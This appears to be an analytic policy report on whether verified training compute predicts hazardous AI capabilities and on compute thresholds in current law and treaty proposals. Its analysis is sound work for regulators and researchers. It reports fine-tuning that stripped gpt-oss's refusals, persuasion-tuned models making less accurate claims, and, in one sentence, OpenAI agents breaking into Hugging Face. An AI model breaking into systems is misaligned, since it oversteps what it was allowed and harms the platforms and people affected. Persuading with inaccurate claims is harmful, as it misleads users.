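Training compute predicted hazardous knowledge about as well as general capability did. But the models included both Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 70B, which took nearly 900 times as much compute to train. A correlation over such a wide range is a poor guide to how models trained with similar compute differ.

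The test is also partly guessable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of the rise in scores with compute may therefore come from better test-taking.

### Removing biological knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model's hazardous knowledge has to grow with its other knowledge. They trained several models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens. One model learned from unfiltered text, while the others learned from text with documents about hazardous biology removed.

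The strict filter dropped every document that contained at least two of about 6,200 listed technical terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler filter used a small language model to choose which of the flagged documents to drop. The filtered models were trained on a little of their text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Training took about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP per model, and filtering added at most 0.83% to that.

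The team also made the test's answers harder to guess. One version left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Another never showed the options together and instead compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer separately.

| Training data | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
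|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Strict filter, then the gentler one in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

On the version with separate options, filtering lowered the models' scores to about chance. On the multiple-choice version, it removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. General scores hardly changed. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the models had the same design and nearly the same compute, and only the data differed.

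The knowledge was also hard to put back. The filtered models still did badly after further training on about 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text. That training used only about 0.04% as much compute as the original training, though, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a determined person could do more. They think good training text would be harder to obtain than the compute.

Another weakness of filtering is that when the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models could use it just as well as the unfiltered one. A model with a search tool might therefore find much of what its developer had removed, although its user could often find the same pages without it. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abusive text. These findings come from small models and multiple-choice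 questions, so they may not carry over fully to models that can work out a missing fact by reasoning.

Removing only part of the biology data from training may do little to reduce what a model knows about biology. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that gpt-oss scored about the same on biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had no such reduction and scores about the same on general tests. The models may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing data, but a model could plausibly learn most of the same facts from the half that remains.

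### How far further training could take gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues estimated how dangerous gpt-oss could become if a skilled and well-funded group trained it further for harmful purposes. OpenAI used the results to decide whether to release the model.

In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's internal tests and lower on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It also scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

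Much of the gain came from the model no longer refusing. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the expert baseline of 20%. The further training therefore reduced refusals far more than it added knowledge. Refusals can make a model look safe on tests, but anyone who can download and modify the model can remove them.

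In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early on promising approaches, not because it lacked knowledge of hacking. This suggests that a developer would improve a model's hacking mainly by making it a better agent in general.

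### Specialised biological models

Some AI systems that matter for biology learn from protein or DNA sequences in the way a language model learns from text. Scientists use them to predict what a sequence does or to propose new sequences. These systems need much less compute than the largest language models. EvolutionaryScale reported about 10^24 FLOP for the largest version of its protein model, ESM3. The largest version of Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. By the formula 6ND, that took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about a seventeenth of the pretraining compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

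Neither model can hold a conversation or write a program, so a general capability index would miss them. Their training data determines what they can do. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and reported that the model handled such sequences poorly as a result. Another developer could include those genomes and train a model with the same amount of compute.

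These models raise a different concern from chatbots because using their output takes laboratory skill. They are more likely to extend what a trained biologist can do than to teach a beginner. For both kinds of model, once there is enough compute to learn from the training data, the contents of that data predict hazardous biological knowledge better than the amount of compute does.

### Persuasion

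In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that tried to change their mind, and rated the opinion again. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

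The models' estimated training compute ranged from 7 × 10^21 to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Each tenfold increase added 1.59 points of persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The gain was similar, at 1.83 points, among open models of different sizes that received the same post-training. So compute makes models more persuasive when post-training stays the same.

Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the relation between training compute and persuasion nearly disappeared. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for a version from August 2024. GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 points and xAI's Grok 3 by 9.1, although outside estimates put their training compute at about 5 and 12 times GPT-4o's, respectively.

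In a direct comparison, the newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one. The researchers attribute the difference to post-training, assuming both versions have the same underlying model. The table gives the increase in training compute that would match the effect of this and other changes, at a rate of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute.

| Change | Gain in points | Equivalent increase in training compute |
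|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 160-fold |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (Llama models) | 2.32 | 29-fold |
| A prompt that asks for facts and evidence | 2.29 | 28-fold |
| Adapting the argument to the individual | 0.43 | 1.9-fold |

These conversions are rough. Given the interval for the compute trend, the first could be anywhere from 44-fold to about 1,900-fold. But even 44-fold is a large increase in compute, and a user can write a better prompt without any more training.

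Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the participant's opinion. At every turn, Llama 3.1 8B wrote at least 12 replies and the second model picked one. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o, which was trained with about 50 times as much compute. The team concludes that people with little compute could build highly persuasive systems. This is only partly convincing, because the second model was a version of GPT-4o, trained on more than 56,000 conversations. Anyone copying the method would need a strong model to choose the replies, or would have to show that a weak one can do it. The method added only 0.63 points on average to models that companies had already post-trained.

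The most persuasive models made the largest number of factual claims. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among the companies' own models. Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

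At least among leading models, a developer's post-training predicts persuasiveness better than compute does. General capability doesn't fully predict it either. GPT-4.5 scores about 10 points above GPT-4o on a general capability index but was less persuasive than the newer version of GPT-4o, although GPT-4o's index score may be for an older version.

### Cyberattacks

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts based on compute with forecasts based on release date. Using 38 models and six general benchmarks, it fitted curves to the older models and checked them on newer ones. Some forecasts predicted the benchmark score directly from compute or date. Others first predicted a measure of general capability, then used it to predict the score. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of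 each period.

| Step in between | Forecast from compute | Forecast from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating, based on users' preferences between answers | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| General score from several benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The most accurate forecast used the date and no compute figure. This makes sense for leading models, because later ones are trained with more compute and better methods. The date is much less useful for predicting ordinary models' scores, since developers release small and large models all the time. When the team predicted scores for all the models in a single step, the error was 14.6 points using the date, 10.2 using compute and 6.8 using the general score, which measures general capability directly. The sample included few leading models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so small differences in the first table mean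 little.

The team then forecast scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. They had to base the forecasts on dates rather than training compute, because developers no longer published compute figures for most leading models. They predicted that by January 2026 the best model would solve 55% of the exercises in a simple setup, and 66% with the best available tools and prompts. They expected scores to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. They warned that these forecasts might be too cautious because the analysis left out the new reasoning models.

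Later results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, support that warning. AISI uses its own tasks, so its results can't show whether the Cybench figures were right, but they show how quickly a trend based on dates can fail. AISI measures the length of cyber task, in an expert's working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, then revised the figure in February 2026 to 4.7 months, at 80% reliability. The revision raises yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than even the faster trend predicted.

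These estimates are uncertain. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and few human completion times for the longest ones. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. In its larger simulations, it allows up to 100 million and finds that recent models would probably improve with more tokens, so the limit on inference compute adds to the uncertainty.

In those simulations, called cyber ranges, a model has to break into a network of computers step by step without human help. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that represents a small, weakly defended company. It also solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

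AISI then built harder ranges. In December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results on the hardest one, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models, both from OpenAI, succeeded every time a run was completed, but the company's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Success depends on a long chain of steps, so this jump doesn't prove that the underlying skill changed suddenly, but it is strong evidence of what the newer models can do. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off, so ordinary users would find it harder to get the same help.

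OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of these models, so it's impossible to say how much of the improvement came from larger training runs. The failures of gpt-oss suggest that better planning, persistence and tool use matter a great deal, and post-training can improve all three. Cyber skill therefore seems to follow general capability, and to follow compute only as closely as general capability does.

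Cyber capabilities also spread quickly to open models. AISI found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI cautions that open models may take longer to match the most recent jumps in closed models' performance.

### From test scores to real harm

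Tests resemble real harm more closely in some fields than in others. Breaking into a simulated network involves much the same work as breaking into a real one, although AISI's simulated networks up to mid-2026 had no defenders who could notice and respond to an attack. The persuasion experiments measured real changes in opinion, and about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. But the participants were paid, and few people may choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot. A newer paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), finds that models are more persuasive than skilled people in written conversation.

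The gap is probably widest in biology, where someone has to do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied it in a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They worked in a laboratory without an instructor for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Of the participants, 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. Those models included GPT-4.5, which had one of the largest training runs known at the time.

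The study mainly measured how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Together these resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76).

So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected it only 36% of the time. Other results favoured the AI group. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though this too could be chance (p = 0.06). The AI group's members also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial, they estimated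 that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but not against a modest one.

Experts and experienced forecasters had expected much more. In a separate survey, they predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. Models of the time already beat experts on written biology tests, which probably encouraged these expectations.

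Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Experts use the right terms in their questions and can recognise a bad answer, while beginners may do neither. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials for the assembly task. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Poor use of the models may have contributed, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. But people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

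Models have improved a lot since the trial ended in August 2025. At the recent pace of 16.6 ECI points a year, the best models would have gained about 22 points by December 2026, as much as the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make fewer errors in analysing sequences, one of the main problems in the trial. The change in cybersecurity shows the risk of relying on old results. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues reported that neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's cyber ranges without hints. Sixteen months later, two models solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run.

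Progress in the laboratory may be slower, because a better model doesn't give a beginner steadier hands or more practice at keeping cells free of contamination. But it could give fewer wrong instructions and detect more of the beginner's mistakes. We can't predict how much that would help from the 2025 trial or from a model's training compute.

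## What can an inspector conclude from a verified compute figure?

Suppose an inspector confirms that a developer trained a new model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, counting both pretraining and post-training. That is about a third more than Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. The inspector can conclude that the developer had a lot of money and chips, and that the model is probably strong for its date. But the model could easily perform like a typical model trained with a seventh of that compute, or with seven times as much. The inspector also can't tell from the figure whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

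### One case worked through

The table expresses each uncertainty as the change in training compute that would have the same effect, which makes the uncertainties easier to compare. The changes are in powers of ten, so a factor of 2 is 0.3 and a factor of 10 is 1.

| Source of uncertainty | Factor in compute | Powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring error | 2 either way | 0.3 either way |
| Scatter between models of the same developer and period | 6.4 either way | 0.8 either way |
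| One year of algorithmic progress | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| The developer's average efficiency, compared with small developers | 2.3 (DeepSeek) to 60 (Microsoft) | 0.4 to 1.8 |
| Post-training after the inspection | 5 to 20 | 0.7 to 1.3 |

The scatter comes from the 41-fold efficiency gap in the comparison of 809 models, and the last row comes from estimates that Heim and Koessler cite.

If the measuring error and the scatter are independent, their squares add:

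√(0.30² + 0.81²) = 0.86

This is a factor of about 7. With 80% probability, the model is as capable as a typical model of its date trained with between 7 × 10^24 and 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the inspector could measure compute perfectly, only the scatter of 0.81 would remain, and the band would be about 6% narrower. On a test where the expected score is 60%, perfect measurement would narrow the likely range from 43–75% to 44–74%.

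This calculation treats both uncertainties as 80% ranges of a bell curve and assumes that the inspector knows when the developer trained the model and how efficient that developer usually is. The true scatter may be smaller than assumed, because some of the 41-fold gap reflects errors in published compute figures, so the calculation partly counts measurement error twice. If the scatter were 0.5 powers of ten, perfect measurement would narrow the band by 14%. The scatter may also be larger for large models. Extra compute raised their scores less in that comparison, so the same scatter in scores would correspond to about 1.4 powers of ten.

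Verification helps much more when the inspector has only a rough outside estimate. For an estimate that Epoch AI would label speculative, the combined band is a factor of 26 either way. Verifying the figure to within a factor of 2 narrows the band to a factor of about 7, and meeting the European Commission's 30% standard narrows it to 6.5. Measuring compute more precisely than that adds almost nothing to what the inspector knows about capability.

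Precision matters more for deciding whether a law applies. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, twice the inspector's figure. With a twofold measurement error, there is a 10% chance that the run crossed it.

The other three rows depend on facts the inspector may not know. One is the date. Compared with a model from two years earlier, the new model would have an effective compute of 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP if efficiency tripled each year, and 5 × 10^27 FLOP if it rose tenfold each year. These estimates differ by a factor of 11, less than the 41-fold scatter between models. With a four-year gap, they would differ by a factor of more than 100.

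Post-training after the inspection can greatly change a model's capabilities while adding little to its compute count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which was probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on MATH Level 5, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The reasoning training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. An extra 10% would raise the inspector's figure by only 0.04 powers of ten, to 5.5 × 10^25. But at the usual rate of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, the 29-point gain on GPQA Diamond would require an increase of 2.4 powers of ten. Part of that gain came from extra inference compute.

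### What high and low figures show

A high figure is good evidence that the developer had substantial resources, and the model is probably strong overall. At the speed Meta achieved, 5 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 35 million H100-hours, which would cost roughly $70 million at $2 an hour. Few organisations would spend that much on a model they expected to be weak. Epoch AI expects new frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the models trained with the most compute. Some large runs still produce disappointing results, as GPT-4.5's apparently did in coding.

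A developer can prove a minimum for the compute used in training by showing the records of a run. Proving a maximum is harder because the developer must also show that it didn't continue the training elsewhere, which means accounting for its other chips and any it rented.

Even a correct low figure rules out fewer capabilities each year as training methods improve. For a distilled model, the figure also usually leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Anyone who judged its capabilities by its own training compute would have been using a figure about 30 times too low. Distillation is now common among leading developers. Meta, for example, used its large Behemoth model to train the smaller Llama 4 models.

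Counting the compute a teacher model uses to write synthetic data solves only part of this problem. Generating such data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining it, according to Epoch AI, and phi-4 is an extreme case. Including it raises the total by only about 0.1 powers of ten. The compute that made the data valuable went into training GPT-4o, which wrote it. Developers also train reward models, which grade another model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and the usual totals leave out that compute too. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used models to build practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and grading rules. Counting rules don't clearly cover the compute used for this.

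A low compute figure is least reassuring for systems with a narrow purpose. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes models with only millions of parameters that the Ukrainian military runs on cheap Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, each about a fourteenth as powerful as an H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Another example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Such systems can matter greatly in a war, although their training compute is far below any threshold in current law.

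### Comparing models, setting a ceiling and finding one danger

An inspector might use a compute figure to compare two models, to estimate the upper limit of what one model can do, or to look for a particular danger. The figure is most useful for comparing models of similar age whose compute differs widely.

Suppose the inspector has also verified a rival's model at 10^25 FLOP. If the two developers are equally efficient and trained their models in the same period, the model with five times the compute should score higher about 78% of the time. A twofold error in both figures lowers this only to 77%. The training date matters much more. If the rival trained its model a year later, the model with more compute should score higher 60% of the time if efficiency improves threefold a year, and only 37% of the time if it improves tenfold.

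A ceiling also weakens over time. The table shows how confident an inspector could be that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP falls short of the level of general ability that a typical model reaches this year with 10^27 FLOP, allowing for both measurement error and scatter.

| When the developer trained the model | Threefold yearly progress | Tenfold yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| This year | 97% | 97% |
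| Next year | 89% | 67% |
| In two years | 70% | 15% |

All these figures hold only if nobody improves the model after the inspection. If later post-training improved it as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, the 97% in the first row would fall to 67%.

The compute figure may be almost useless for judging a particular danger. Filtering the training data left two models with nearly the same compute and general scores but very different knowledge of hazardous biology. Post-training affected models' persuasiveness more than large differences in compute did. An inspector who wants to know about one danger therefore has to examine the training data or test the model. Even if a test measures capability well, capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, as Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They advise regulators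 to set thresholds with a margin of safety for this kind of uncertainty.

### Missed models and false alarms

Because a verified compute figure leaves a model's capabilities uncertain, a legal compute threshold can miss a dangerous model or cover a harmless one.

Suppose developers train 1,000 models a year: 600 with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, 300 with about 3 × 10^25 and 100 with about 3 × 10^26. These counts are invented. A model counts as dangerous if its general ability is at least that of a typical model trained this year with 10^26 FLOP. Efficiency triples every year, models scatter around the trend as before, and the regulator measures compute perfectly.

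| Models trained | Dangerous models | Missed at 10^26 | False alarms at 10^26 | Missed at 10^25 | False alarms at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 148 | 69 | 21 | 5 | 257 |
| Next year | 271 | 177 | 6 | 31 | 160 |
| In two years | 444 | 345 | 1 | 116 | 72 |

This year, the higher threshold misses nearly half of the dangerous models, even though the regulator placed it exactly where a typical model becomes dangerous. Lowering it to 10^25 catches 64 more dangerous models but adds 236 false alarms. In two years, the same change catches 229 more and adds only 71 false alarms, so the case for the lower threshold gets stronger with time.

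Whether 236 false alarms are too many depends on what the law requires after each one. A false alarm does fairly little harm if the developer only has to notify a regulator and run some tests, but it may keep a useful product off the market if the law forbids the model. The table is also based on the assumption that danger rises exactly in step with general ability. This is roughly true of hacking but much less so of biology or persuasion, where both kinds of error would be more common.

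The number of models above a fixed threshold will probably grow as training runs get larger. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A regulator could probably examine that many models, though not all of them in great depth.

### What current laws count

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. According to Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, the total includes compute used for anything done to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

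Under Article 52, a developer can contest the presumption by sending arguments with its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its test results, training data and number of users. The inspector's model, at five times the threshold, would be covered unless its developer won an exception.

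Under the Commission's guidelines for the Act, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP for the model in the example. This spares small companies that adapt a large model for their customers from a provider's duties. But reasoning training can greatly improve a model while using less than a tenth of the original compute, so a company could do this without taking on those duties.

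California's SB 53 uses a higher threshold. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model by the time it deploys it, and the strictest duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. Because the threshold is part of the definition, a developer above it can't avoid the law by arguing that its model is harmless, and a regulator can't extend the law to a dangerous model below it. An earlier version of the bill included such models and let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but lawmakers removed both provisions, according to an analysis for the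 California State Assembly.

If 5 × 10^25 FLOP is the total, the inspector's model is below California's threshold. If the figure covered only pretraining, and the developer then used as much compute again on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 10^26 FLOP. An inspector therefore needs to know which stages a figure covers before comparing it with a legal threshold.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but also required that the compute cost more than $100 million. That version also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, so a distilled model could be covered even though its own compute figure leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's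 law. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study by the American think tank AEI. The federal government has no such threshold in force. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

California may soon revise its definition. The Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. By law, the department is supposed to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Training compute does well on all three criteria, but test scores can't meet the second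 because developers can't test a model before training it.

### The dispute over thresholds

Heim and Koessler make the best-known case for compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate its compute before it starts training, so a regulator can act early. A cloud company can confirm the amount without revealing the developer's code or data. More compute also costs more, so the rules fall mainly on companies that can afford to comply. And a developer that trains with less compute to avoid the rules will usually get a weaker model.

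They want the filter only to show regulators which models may pose large-scale risks and to make developers spend enough on understanding those risks. A regulator could also require some precautions from the start, but should drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. Lasting restrictions should depend on better evidence than compute. Many false alarms are acceptable when a threshold is used this way. Missed models are the greater problem, because the filter gives no reason to test them.

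Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that fixed thresholds would soon be out of date. Hooker pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones and suggested adjusting thresholds as the field changes, for example to cover a top percentage of each year's models. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises real problems but misjudges what thresholds are for, and that efficiency gains weaken a threshold gradually.

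Two years later, Hooker's warning about fixed thresholds looks right. The change may have been gradual, but it has already put some of the best models below 10^26 FLOP. Hooker's moving threshold, which is based on each year's top models, also has a weakness. If the largest runs keep growing, the threshold will rise while the compute needed for any particular danger falls. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable but let more dangerous ones through.

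Heim and Koessler see better efficiency as a reason to lower a compute threshold. Evidence that models just above the threshold are safe would be a reason to raise it, as would the growing number of small organisations that can afford to cross it.

Gupta and Reddie criticize the wider assumption that danger depends mainly on compute. They argue that American officials never clearly defined the harm they wanted to prevent, so compute began as a proxy for danger and became the thing they tried to control. This also made the rules easy to drop. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a framework that restricted exports of chips and the most compute-intensive models. Within four months, it announced that it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. In December 2025, the government allowed sales of H200 chips to approved Chinese customers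 in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie say that nobody had to show these changes were safe because the harm had never been defined.

Their examples of small military systems are strong evidence against relying on compute thresholds for national security as a whole, but weaker evidence against using compute as a first filter for general-purpose models, which was never meant to find a targeting system with a few million parameters. Heim and Koessler also say that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. Gupta and Reddie propose regularly updated tests of what a system can do, covering its data and algorithms as well as its compute, but someone would still have to decide which systems to test first.

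Anthropic's current position lies between these views. The company supported SB 53 with its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish said that the higher threshold alone could miss strong models. As an example, McCandlish cited the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and said the rules didn't cover it because they relied on the 10^26 threshold. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI hasn't published the compute of its recent models. McCandlish also expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, since the company believes it trains more efficiently. In addition to a lower threshold, McCandlish wants rules to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

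The main public critic of the lower threshold is David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. In October 2026, he warned that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later said that the threshold is about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models and would favour the richest laboratories over smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

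Sacks has a point about cost. At $2 per H100-hour, reaching the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A revenue test like California's would exempt most such companies. The comparison with leading models is less convincing because it puts them at about 10^27 FLOP, or 100 times the threshold. Some of the Anthropic models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than 10 times the threshold.

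Safety advocates also attacked the draft, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft.

Newer proposals give compute a smaller role. In November 2026, California's government recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and deployment (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Three bills in Congress would create a federal regulator to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones, and one of the bills would require the regulator's approval before any release (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Under rules like these, the regulator might still use compute figures to choose which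 models to examine first, but a model's release would depend on its test results.

### Compute caps in treaty proposals

Some proposed treaties would go further and forbid training runs above a certain size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) calls its version a "Compute Pause Button". Governments would track advanced chips from the factory to the user, license their sale, and limit their production. The chips could also contain tamper-proof limits on how many operations they perform or how many of them work together. Errors are more serious under a cap than under a reporting threshold, because a run above the cap can't go ahead even if the model would have been harmless.

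A fixed cap slows progress but does not stop it. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow a hundredfold, assuming that the compute of the largest runs would otherwise grow fourfold a year.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Without a cap | With a fixed cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.9 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |

The cap causes a delay of more than two years with threefold efficiency gains, or about nine months with tenfold gains. The real delay might be longer, because some new methods save more compute in larger runs, so developers under a cap would never get the full benefit. But the cap applies only to training, and owners could still improve their models' results with more inference compute unless the treaty limited that too.

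Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that better algorithms would make any fixed compute cap outdated. They propose that a panel of experts revise it regularly, with the power to act fast. The panel would follow models' scores on a broad set of capability tests. When a model reached a given level with less compute than earlier models needed, the panel could lower the cap. The panel would not use the tests to judge directly whether a model is safe, because the tests might miss dangers nobody has thought of.

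This is a sensible way to adjust the cap, but the cap would change only after someone had trained the more efficient model, and a developer that keeps its methods secret might never give the panel a reason to act. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin because capability tests are still imprecise, and slow revision is another reason for one. If the panel revised the cap once a year, the cap would have to start at a third of the dangerous amount to allow for threefold progress, or at a tenth to allow for tenfold. Variation between models would require a further margin, because a model at the 90th percentile needs only about a sixth of the usual compute.

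Lowering the cap also makes cheating harder to detect. The table shows how many H100 chips, running at Meta's speed, could reach the cap in 90 days. The cap starts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and falls just fast enough to keep capability constant.

| Time since the treaty began | Chips needed, threefold yearly progress | Chips needed, tenfold yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 16,000 | 16,000 |
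| One year | 5,400 | 1,600 |
| Two years | 1,800 | 160 |
| Three years | 600 | 16 |

A cluster of 16,000 chips is hard to hide because it needs a large building and a great deal of power. If efficiency improved tenfold a year for three years, 16 chips could train an equally capable model, and they would fit in two ordinary servers. That rate is an extreme assumption, especially since efficiency gains seem to be smaller in small runs, but even 600 chips would be hard to find in a country that wanted to conceal them. A cheater could also use fewer chips for longer. Inspectors would then have to rely more on records of who bought every advanced chip, including those sold before the treaty.

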